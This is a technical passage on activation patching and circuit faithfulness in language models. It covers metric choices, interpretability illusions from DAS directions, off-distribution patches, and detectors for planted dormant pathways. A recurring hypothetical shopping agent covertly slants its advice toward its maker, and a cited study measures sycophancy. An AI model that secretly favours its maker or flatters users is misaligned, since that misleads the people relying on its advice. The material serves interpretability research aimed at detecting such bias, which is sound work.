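Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages for the IOI circuit. When Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages of individual prompts instead, the scores were substantially higher. The scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. The circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts, and averaging partly cancels the high and low scores. Miller and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

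*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* disputes part of this criticism. In its experiments, the most extreme scores came mainly from prompts where the full model responded very little to the difference between the clean and corrupted versions, which made the score's denominator tiny. On one prompt about subject-verb agreement, a circuit of 31 connections missed the full model's response by 27%, while some larger circuits missed it by about 80 times the size of that response. The absolute errors tended to be smaller on such prompts. The paper concludes that the ratio of averages is the better summary because it gives these prompts little weight.

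That explains the outliers, but not why Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scored consistently higher on sentences where the repeated name comes first than on those where it comes second. This held for both ways of averaging. Giving little weight to prompts with small preferences also isn't always desirable. When two services are almost equally good, an honest agent would be nearly indifferent, so a slight bias could decide the recommendation. Plotting each prompt's logit difference before and after the ablation would show these cases without dividing by a tiny number.

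Researchers still use both calculations. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic errors, averages the ratios and adds connections to a circuit until the score lies between 99% and 101%, so the choice of calculation affects which circuit the search returns as well as its score. Wu and Barez cap the error at 100% to limit how much a single prompt can distort the score. A circuit at 215% of the full model's effect therefore counts as a failure.

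Datta and colleagues average patching effects by weighting each by its absolute size. If a component scores 0.5 in one case and 0 in nine others, its ordinary average is 0.05 but its weighted average is 0.5. This keeps rare effects from disappearing, but the average no longer distinguishes them from effects that occur every time.

Prompts with different sentence structures may also need separate averages. On one subject-verb agreement prompt in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, GPT-2 small gave the expected verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the unexpected form. The circuit found on that prompt kept a difference of 0.07, but a circuit found on a sentence with a different structure from the same task reversed it to −0.22.

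Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how much a circuit's faithfulness can vary when only the sample of test prompts changes. With 200 prompts, the median variation was 5.6 percentage points. It was about 122 points in one case where the full model scored almost the same as a model with everything ablated.

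### Behaviour that takes more than one token

An agent may slant its advice over several paragraphs, and no pair of tokens captures that. One solution is to find a point in the text where a single token shows which option the model has chosen. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies whether models attribute a statement to a source. Its metric is the logit difference between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* similarly examines individual choices within a long chain of reasoning, such as which premise the model uses next.

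The owner of the shopping agent could supply the start of a reply, up to "I would choose", and compare the logits for the names of two services. This is precise, but it measures only the final choice. It would not show if the agent described the rival's drawbacks at length but left out those of its maker's service.

Names are often longer than one token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) follows the common practice of using only the first token, which fails if both names begin with the same one. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values from bar charts, the metric covers the complete answer. The method, called teacher forcing, feeds the model a fixed answer $a$ token by token and adds up the log probabilities:

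$$S(a) = \sum_{t} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input and $a_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The difference between two answers' scores replaces the logit difference in the usual patching formula.

The same method works for entire replies. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compares the log probabilities of replies that people preferred and replies they rejected. Chaudhury copied activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, one layer at a time, and found the strongest effects in the middle layers. Because the study used only one pair of models and 80 pairs of replies, it illustrates the metric better than it shows where training changes a model.

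Scores for whole replies depend heavily on length. If tokens have an average log probability of −1, a 60-token reply scores 10 lower than a 50-token reply just because it is longer. Differences in style can also affect the score more than the difference being studied. Using replies that differ only in the service they favour reduces both problems, though the agent might never write either reply. Reward models avoid the difficulty because they already output one score for the whole reply, and *reward-lens* uses the change in that score as its patching metric.

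A more direct approach is to examine the text that the patched model generates. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) does this with Llama 3.1 8B and also reports a numerical score, the drop in the original answer's probability divided by the probability that remains. A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 gives a score of 17. As with other ratios, a small denominator can inflate the result, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.005 would give 179.

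Someone then has to judge what the generated text recommends. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used a measure that would suit slanted advice, although the study did not involve patching. The researchers asked models for an independent assessment of a person's opinion or conduct, then for a reply to that person. Another language model rated the stance of both texts, and the researchers measured sycophancy as the shift in stance, so that a polite tone did not count as agreement. Three expert annotators labelled 140 examples to check the ratings.

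Such checks matter because language models are imperfect judges. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) examines how their scores change with irrelevant features, such as an added academic-style citation. A patch that makes the agent's replies sound more scholarly could therefore change a judge's rating without changing the advice.

Generating and rating full replies for hundreds of components is also slow, and a rating with only a few categories can miss partial effects. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* measures both the margin between the model's options and the choice it makes. The owner could likewise use both, measuring the margin at one decision point for every component and then generating full replies for the few that stand out.

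## When a patch works through a pathway the model does not use

In an interpretability illusion, an intervention changes a model's output as expected, but the natural interpretation of that result is false. If patching part of an activation makes the model behave as though something in the prompt had changed, people naturally conclude that the model represents that information in the part they replaced. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be wrong when the replaced part is a direction inside an activation.

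### Patching along a direction

The experiments described so far replaced whole activations. But there is much evidence that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, which rarely line up with single neurons or whole components. Researchers therefore also patch along one direction only. Let $a$ be the activation in the run to be patched, $a'$ the activation from the other run, and $v$ a vector of length 1. Then

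$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (v^\top a' - v^\top a)\,v$$

Here $v^\top a$ measures how far the activation extends along $v$. The patch replaces this number with its value from the other run and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. To patch a subspace of several dimensions, the researcher adds $VV^\top(a' - a)$ instead, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors.

An activation with thousands of numbers has too many directions to try one by one. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find a direction $v$. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains $v$ until patching along $v$ changes the output in the desired way. The training objective does not depend on how the model arrives at that output.

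A patch along $v$ can work only if the two prompts differ along $v$ and later layers respond to $v$. A direction that carries the information meets both conditions, but so does a mixture of two unrelated directions if the prompts differ along one and later layers respond to the other.

### A network that copies its input

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It multiplies its input $x$ by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, then outputs the sum of those units weighted by (0, 2, 1). The hidden state is therefore $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$.

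The first hidden unit is causally disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input, although changing it would change the output. Only the third transmits information from the input to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1 along the sum of the disconnected and dormant directions, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden states (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1) have components $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$. The patch therefore adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2, 2, 0)$, which gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1) and the output $2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$.

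| What the researcher patches | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of the first and second directions | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First direction minus the second | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

The sum direction is as good as the third unit if judged by the output alone. But when the sum direction is patched, the third unit still holds the old input, 1. The remaining 4 in the output comes from the second unit, which is never active when the network runs normally. The patch turned a difference that doesn't affect the output into activity in a unit that does.

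The last two rows offer another way to describe the result. Patching along the sum raises the output by 4, and patching along the difference lowers it by 4. On natural inputs the hidden state always changes equally along both directions, so their effects cancel, but patching along only one direction leaves its effect uncancelled.

The patch is strongest when its direction combines the disconnected and dormant directions equally. If the patched direction is at an angle $\alpha$ to the disconnected direction, the patch changes the activation along the dormant direction in proportion to $\cos\alpha \sin\alpha$, which peaks at 45 degrees.

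### An MLP layer in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send later heads a signal about position, roughly "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second name". Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8.

The experiment used pairs such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with the first two names reversed. The right answer is "Mary" in both, but the position signal differs. Swapping only that signal should make the model answer "John". Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on names and sentence templates not used in training.

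The table shows the percentage of the original logit difference that each patch removed. Above 100%, the patched model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one on average. A negative percentage means the patch increased the difference in favor of the right name.

| Patched at layer 8 | Logit difference removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
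| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP moved it slightly the wrong way. The layer's structure explains how that can happen. The MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers, then uses a matrix to compress them into the 768 it writes to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on anything later. These form the matrix's nullspace, and the dimensions at right angles to them form its rowspace.

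Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into a disconnected part in the nullspace and a connected part in the rowspace. Patching along the connected part alone removed only 13.5% of the logit difference. The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture the theory predicts. The MLP's output hardly affected which name the later heads attended to without the patch, but strongly shifted their attention towards the wrong name with it.

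The residual-stream direction passed the same test, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. It was also similar to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The S-inhibition heads were the only heads whose output along the residual-stream direction depended on the order of the names, as the published circuit predicts.

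Patching more dimensions did not solve the problem. Patching a learned 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP removed 62% of the logit difference. The figure fell to 17% when Makelov and colleagues separated the connected and disconnected parts of the subspace's directions, so that differences in one part could no longer activate the other.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in factual recall. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly and trained a direction in an MLP for each pair, so that patching along it would, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches often succeeded, but patching only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output, or patching the whole MLP activation, had almost no effect.

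This result also bears on model editing. The ROME study of factual recall introduced a method that overwrites a fact with a small change to one MLP's output matrix. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a subspace intervention that depends on the disconnected part closely approximates these edits. An edit can therefore create a pathway for the new fact in a layer that never held the old one. If the owner of a shopping agent edits one layer and the agent stops favouring its maker, the edit may be useful, but it doesn't show that the bias was in that layer.

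### Running the test

For a direction in an MLP's hidden activations, a practitioner can proceed as follows:

1. Train the direction on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another, with different names and sentence templates.
2. Patch the whole MLP activation at the same position. Be suspicious if this does nothing or moves the output the other way.
3. Split the direction using the MLP's output matrix $W$. The connected part is $v_{\text{row}} = W^{+}W v$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, and the disconnected part is $v_{\text{null}} = v - v_{\text{row}}$.
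4. Rescale $v_{\text{row}}$ to length 1, patch along it alone, and compare the effect with that of the full direction.
5. Compare how far apart the two kinds of prompt are along each part. In an illusion, they differ mainly along $v_{\text{null}}$.

The rescaling is easy to forget, but without it a good direction could appear to fail. A patch uses the direction twice, once to measure the difference between the runs and once to add that difference back, so halving the direction's length cuts the patch to a quarter of its size.

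There is no agreed cutoff. The MLP direction kept 29% of its effect and the residual-stream direction kept 91%, so both cases were clear, but someone whose direction keeps 60% has to decide how to interpret the result.

The residual stream is harder to test, because later components together read all of its dimensions. In place of the rowspace, Makelov and colleagues used the 192 dimensions that feed the queries of the three name mover heads. They could do so only because earlier work had identified those heads. For a new behaviour, the user would first have to find which components read the signal.

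Makelov and colleagues still recommend searching for directions in the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers add at a token position goes through it, so no earlier component can send the signal around the patch. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) relies on this advice, defending its patches partly because they were made in the residual stream. It adds that its method looks for subspaces that are nearly independent of one another and does not reward a large patching effect. In the toy network, such a method would not separate the sum and difference directions, because the values along them are always equal.

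### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first turn the test into a definition, under which a direction is illusory if patching along it works much better than patching along its connected part alone. They then apply this definition to the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier of the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the full direction gives 5, but patching along the connected part gives only 1.8, so the definition classifies the correct explanation as an illusion.

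That result depends on leaving out the rescaling.

| Direction | Full patch | Connected part, original length | Connected part, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Sum of the first and second | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale, as Wu and colleagues note. This closes the gap, though Wu and colleagues expected it to widen. Their objection still holds in another form, because the rescaled test also finds no illusion in the sum direction, which was supposed to be illusory. The toy network has a single output, so the connected part of every direction points the same way, and the test can't distinguish between the directions. An MLP in GPT-2 outputs 768 numbers, so the connected parts of different directions can differ and the test can be informative.

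Their broader, geometric argument is that natural inputs make activations vary in many directions, and some of that variation can lie in the nullspace of later layers, so a faithful representation can have a disconnected part too. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in the layer 8 MLP will be common, but consider them facts about how networks represent information. In their view, the toy network computes $x - x + x$, which contains two copies of the input, and both are valid descriptions of what it does.

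Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. In GPT-2, patching the MLP direction switched the answer on only 4.2% of prompts, although the model gets about 92% of such prompts right. They count this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the share of the logit difference removed is a ratio, so it can be large when the model had almost no preference to begin with.

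This is a fair criticism of the metric, but GPT-2 clearly favoured the right name on these prompts, with an average logit difference of about 3.3. Removing 46.7% of that difference lowers the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 27 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads carry the position signal, so we should not expect a single component to switch the answer by itself.

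The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction only has to make the model return one particular answer, and that many directions could do so without showing how the model recalls facts. Makelov and colleagues avoided this problem in the IOI experiment by testing on new names and templates.

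Wu and colleagues also argue that comparing how far prompts differ along each part (step 5 above) does not give causal evidence, because an activation can correlate strongly with a concept and still have little effect on the output. The comparison is indeed weak on its own, and patching along each part gives better evidence.

### Why the layer 8 direction still looks suspicious

Makelov and colleagues concede that calling an explanation false requires a definition of the true one, which nobody has. The layer 8 MLP could contain two signals about name order that cancel each other out. They consider this unlikely, and their best evidence against it comes from replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

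They gave a random MLP the same inputs as the real one and scaled its weights to make its outputs similar in size. They then trained a direction in its hidden activations and added the effect of patching along that direction to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the success of the patch can't depend on what the layer learned. Wu and colleagues' reply does not discuss this experiment.

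We should also expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the residual stream, so its hidden activations usually contain a trace of the signal even if the layer does not use it. To check this, Makelov and colleagues shifted the residual stream in GPT-2 small one way or the other along a random direction, by only 1% of its normal size. A simple classifier correctly identified which way they had shifted it 87% of the time from the MLP's hidden activations. The MLP can also write in almost any direction, because its output matrix has full rank. DAS can therefore combine a trace that differs between prompts with a way to change the output.

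Known circuits use only a minority of a model's components. If every MLP along the way contains a direction that seems to carry the signal, it would be surprising if all of those MLPs were part of the circuit. Makelov and colleagues conclude that at least some of the directions must be illusory, but this does not show that any particular one is.

The argument also assumes that heads and MLPs are meaningful units. Makelov and colleagues point out that a researcher can rotate the toy network's axes so that the sum direction becomes the axis that carries the signal, while the other two become disconnected and dormant. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden activations with the residual stream, and they object that different types of component have different functions.

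### What the two sides still dispute

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they switched the answer on 4% of prompts through the MLP and 70% through the residual stream. They too concluded that the MLPs carry hardly any information about name position.

The positions have also moved closer. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the conference version of the original paper. In that version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) keep the word "illusion" but accept part of the criticism about training, adding that the effect seems strongest when the training overfits to a small dataset.

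Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, still describe the dormant-pathway interpretation as disputed, and it remains open whether the cancelling signals count as part of the model's mechanism. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction in the layer 8 MLP reduces the logit difference by 46.7% and the whole activation increases it by 8%, the rest of the activation must increase it by about 55 percentage points. This holds whether the two parts are a real mechanism or a by-product of the layer's geometry, so it can't decide between them. The same reasoning applies to the residual-stream direction, which had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute such excess effects largely to the training objective.

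Whether such a patch counts as evidence depends on the claim. Patching the layer 8 direction can push GPT-2 towards the wrong name, but this gives little reason to believe that GPT-2 uses that direction to choose a name, and the result for the whole MLP is evidence that it doesn't. The owner of the shopping agent wants to know what the agent does when nobody intervenes, so a direction that fails the rowspace test should not count as evidence of a hidden loyalty.

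### States that the model never produces

The toy network's hidden state is always $(x, 0, x)$, so it never reaches (3, 2, 1) on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied how common such states are by testing three kinds of intervention on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two classes of input, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and patching with a version of DAS. They measured the earth mover's distance between the altered states and natural ones, which is how far one cloud of points has to move to match the other. For all three interventions, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. This shows that sets of altered states differ from natural ones, but not what share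 of individual patches go off-distribution.

Some divergence from natural states is unavoidable even when the researcher does not train a direction. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. If the researcher takes the first coordinate from a state at $(r, 0)$ and the second from a state at $(0, r)$, the result is $(r, r)$, which is 41% further from the centre than any natural state can be. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this problem.

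Being off-distribution is not enough to discredit a patch. In the toy network, patching the third unit, which actually carries the signal, gives (1, 0, 5). This state is at a distance of 2.8 from the nearest natural state, farther than the misleading patch, which is at 2.4.

Grant and colleagues therefore ask what the divergence does. They call it harmless if it lies in the behavioural nullspace, the set of changes that make no difference to the later computation. If $\psi$ is that computation and $X$ a set of states, a change $d$ belongs to the behavioural nullspace when

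$$\psi(x + d) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For example, if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive or negative, changing the number from 2 to 5 is harmless, even if 5 never occurs with the rest of the state.

Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, such as a neuron that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three neurons that assigns an input to class A if any neuron is active. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second neuron, and the two kinds of class B input activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the network assign both kinds to class A, which looks like complete success to a researcher who checks only the classifications. But one kind is assigned to class A through the third neuron, which no natural input activates.

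Activating a hidden pathway can also cause what Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change, which appears only in other contexts. They extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. With the third neuron active, the network still outputs A when the context number is below 0.75. At 0.9 it outputs C, although no natural input would produce C at that value.

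Their practical check finds natural states of the intended class close to the patched state and uses them to estimate the nearest plausible natural state. It then adds the difference between the patched state and this estimate to many other states. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, the check classifies the divergence as harmless.

Such a check can miss the problem in the toy network. The intended state for input 5 is (5, 0, 5), and the misleading patch gives (3, 2, 1). The difference, (−2, 2, −4), changes the output by $2 \cdot 2 - 4 = 0$ whatever state it is added to, so the check would classify it as harmless. That classification is correct if the claim is about the network's output, but wrong if it is about which hidden unit carries the signal. Grant and colleagues stress that harm depends on the claim, and acknowledge that they have no general method for classifying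 it.

They also show that an extra training term can keep DAS patches closer to natural states without losing accuracy, though closer states can still activate hidden pathways. They advise researchers to report any divergence outside the nullspace and to repeat the intervention in different contexts. If a patch seems to remove a bias from the agent's shopping advice, the agent's owner would therefore also test it on other tasks, such as summarising mail, where it might have effects that did not appear with the shopping prompts.

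## Checks that separate the model's effect from the method's

If a learned patch changes the output, the change may reflect the model's own mechanism or the training that found the patch. Each of three recent checks compares the patch with something this training did not shape: a patch of the entire activation, the normal activity of later neurons, or a network with random weights.

### Comparing a part with the whole

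Whole-state patching replaces the entire activation at a location, so the user doesn't have to choose or train a direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz use it as the reference for every learned patch. It transfers exactly what the model computed at that location on the other prompt, so its effect is the one the model itself passes on through that location.

A direction is only a part of the activation, yet patching along it can change the output more than patching the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' activations, let $w$ measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate, and let $d$ be a direction of length 1. If we ignore the curvature of the later computation, then

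$$\text{whole-state effect} = w^\top \Delta \qquad\qquad \text{effect along } d = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

The second effect is the output's response to $d$ multiplied by the distance between the prompts along $d$. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these products add up to $w^\top\Delta$. One product can therefore exceed the total only if the others together move the output in the opposite direction.

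For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the output is their sum, so $w = (1, 1)$. The two prompts' activations differ by 1 in the first number and agree on the second, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$.

| What the researcher patches | Change in the activation | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First number | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Second number | (0, 0) | 0 |
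| Direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction perpendicular to that | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Patching the halfway direction has an extra effect because it raises the second number, which is the same across the prompts. Patching the perpendicular direction lowers that number by the same amount, so the two changes cancel when the whole activation is patched. The negative effect in the last row is therefore not a separate mechanism that opposes the first. If the output depended only on the second number, patching the whole activation would have no effect, but patching the halfway direction would still have an effect of 0.5, as with the dormant pathway in the toy network.

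The effect of a single direction can exceed the whole-state effect, and the possible excess grows with the angle $\theta$ between $\Delta$ and $w$. The largest single-direction effect is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times the whole-state effect, which is 1.2 times at 45 degrees and 3.4 times at 80 degrees.

### The training objective sets the size of the effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the readout, the residual stream at the final position after the last layer. Only normalisation and the conversion to logits follow, so patching the whole state there has the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. They call this the total effect, $T$. In tasks where every pair of prompts contrasts the same two answers, the median angle at the readout was 79.7 degrees, so a large excess was possible.

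One of their tasks uses short movie reviews, such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and measures whether the model then calls the film "great" or "terrible". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a DAS direction trained with cross-entropy, the usual objective, moved the logit difference by 3.0 times $T$, or three times as much as swapping in a review of the opposite kind. The effect also exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$.

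Cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the patched model is certain of the new answer, so it keeps rewarding a larger effect after the patch has matched the real prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, penalising the squared distance from $T$ instead. From the same starting directions, DAS now ended a median of 3% from $T$. The size of the effect at the readout therefore depended mainly on the training objective.

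Inside the network, the whole-state effect varies by location and has to be measured. In six small models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small (median 0.04 times $T$). Training DAS to match $T$ no longer solves the problem here, because a single location usually carries only part of the total effect. DAS trained that way still exceeded whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 times $T$. Its effect stayed close to that of whole-state patching only when it was trained to match the location's own whole-state effect.

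A user who ranks methods by how strongly their patches change the output is partly ranking them by how much their objectives reward a large effect. CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues released in 2024, scores methods this way, and DAS scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching on the median task. The released code swaps two token positions, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. When Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected this, several other methods came close to whole-state patching on those tasks, but DAS still scored above it on all 19. On the other ten tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 published results, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600.

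### A three-step report

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone who reports a learned effect do the following:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same location. Inside the network, also measure what the location adds when another part of the sentence is patched with it, and use the larger result as the reference.
2. Divide the learned effect by the reference. If the confidence interval of this ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
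3. If the learned effect is clearly above zero but the reference is not, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the location.

They also repeat the patch with all later attention patterns fixed at their unpatched values, to measure how much of the effect comes from redirecting attention. The whole procedure needs at most five patched runs per pair of prompts, and their library, OwnEffect, computes the results. The table shows four locations in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects as multiples of $T$. The last row comes from a different sentence, about a doctor and a vaccination.

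| Location | Reference | DAS | Ratio | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | none | 0.43 |

The model passes only a tenth of the total effect through "cherished" at layer 10, and nearly all of the DAS effect there disappears when attention can't change. Without the reference, "cherished" at that layer would look like the most important word in the review. The reference may include an effect that needs both words, so the ratio of 0.62 at "sweet" is not evidence against DAS.

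The comparison measures the size of an effect, which doesn't establish whether the direction is the right one. In the toy network, the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole hidden state, so its ratio is 1 and it passes. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in GPT-2 has a ratio of 1.14, although several other tests support it. A ratio above 1 is therefore a reason to make a smaller claim about the effect, but it doesn't show that the direction is wrong.

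The reference can also be too low. It misses effects that the model carries through the earlier tokens of a phrase, or through three or more parts of the sentence together. And if two prompts differ in a second way that shifts the output in the opposite direction, whole-state patching includes that shift, so even a good direction can have a larger effect than the reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked for this in agreement tasks whose prompts changed the noun as well as its number. When they changed only the number, DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 cases. The agent's owner could have this problem with two shopping prompts that differ in price as well as in who profits.

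### Planting a pathway to see who finds it

A patch can have an ordinary effect and still work through a pathway that the model never uses. In a real model, nobody knows which successful patches work this way, so nobody can measure how well a detector finds them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding dormant pathways to Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. They used two tasks. In the gender task, the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is".

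Each planted unit reads the input of a later MLP, $\tilde{x}$, along some direction $u$:

$$a = \max(0,\; u^\top \tilde{x} - b)$$

Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u^\top\tilde{x}$ on any of their prompts. The planted unit therefore stays at zero when the model runs normally, and the model's answers don't change. A patch that moves the later state past the threshold activates the unit, which then pushes the model toward one of the answers. To test whether a successful patch relied on the planted units, Liu and Chen switch them off. If the answer flips back, the patch succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

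The configurations used four kinds of pathway. The planted units could write directly to the output, drive one existing neuron, or drive 64 existing neurons. In the fourth kind, they drove 128 neurons but kept each one within its normal range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not reliably catch bad patches in Liu and Chen's tests. They tried the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest (local PCA). They scored each detector by its AUC, here the probability that it ranks a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one. On the gender task, both distances had an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46 in every model and with every kind of pathway, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Neither exceeded 0.62 on the agreement task.

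Successes through a planted pathway thus tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. A user who threw out the most unnatural patches would often discard genuine results and keep the false ones. The more elaborate check from Grant and colleagues, which adds the unnatural part of a patched state to other states, did better on some tasks but was unreliable, with AUCs from 0.23 to 0.87.

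### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen get better results by looking at what happens after the patch. Their Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) measures how much of the decision remains when later neurons have to behave as they do on natural prompts.

1. Run natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final position, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
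2. Run the patched model and record its logit difference, $LD$.
3. Run it again, but limit every later neuron to its recorded range for the answer that the patched model gave. Call the new logit difference $LD_{\text{limited}}$.
4. Divide the lost preference by the size of a typical preference on natural prompts:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{limited}})\big)}{\text{median}\,|LD_{\text{natural}}|}$$

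If a patched model prefers "she" by 5, the limited run prefers it by 1, and a typical preference is 4, then HPC is 1, because unusual activity added as much to the preference as the model typically shows for an answer. If the unusual part of a patch does not affect later neurons, HPC is 0, however far the patched activation is from natural ones.

When the pathways pushed single neurons out of their normal range, HPC had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 for every model and task. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a planted unit that writes to the output has a natural range of zero. Limiting it to that range switches it off, which is almost how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. They describe these cases as a sanity check.

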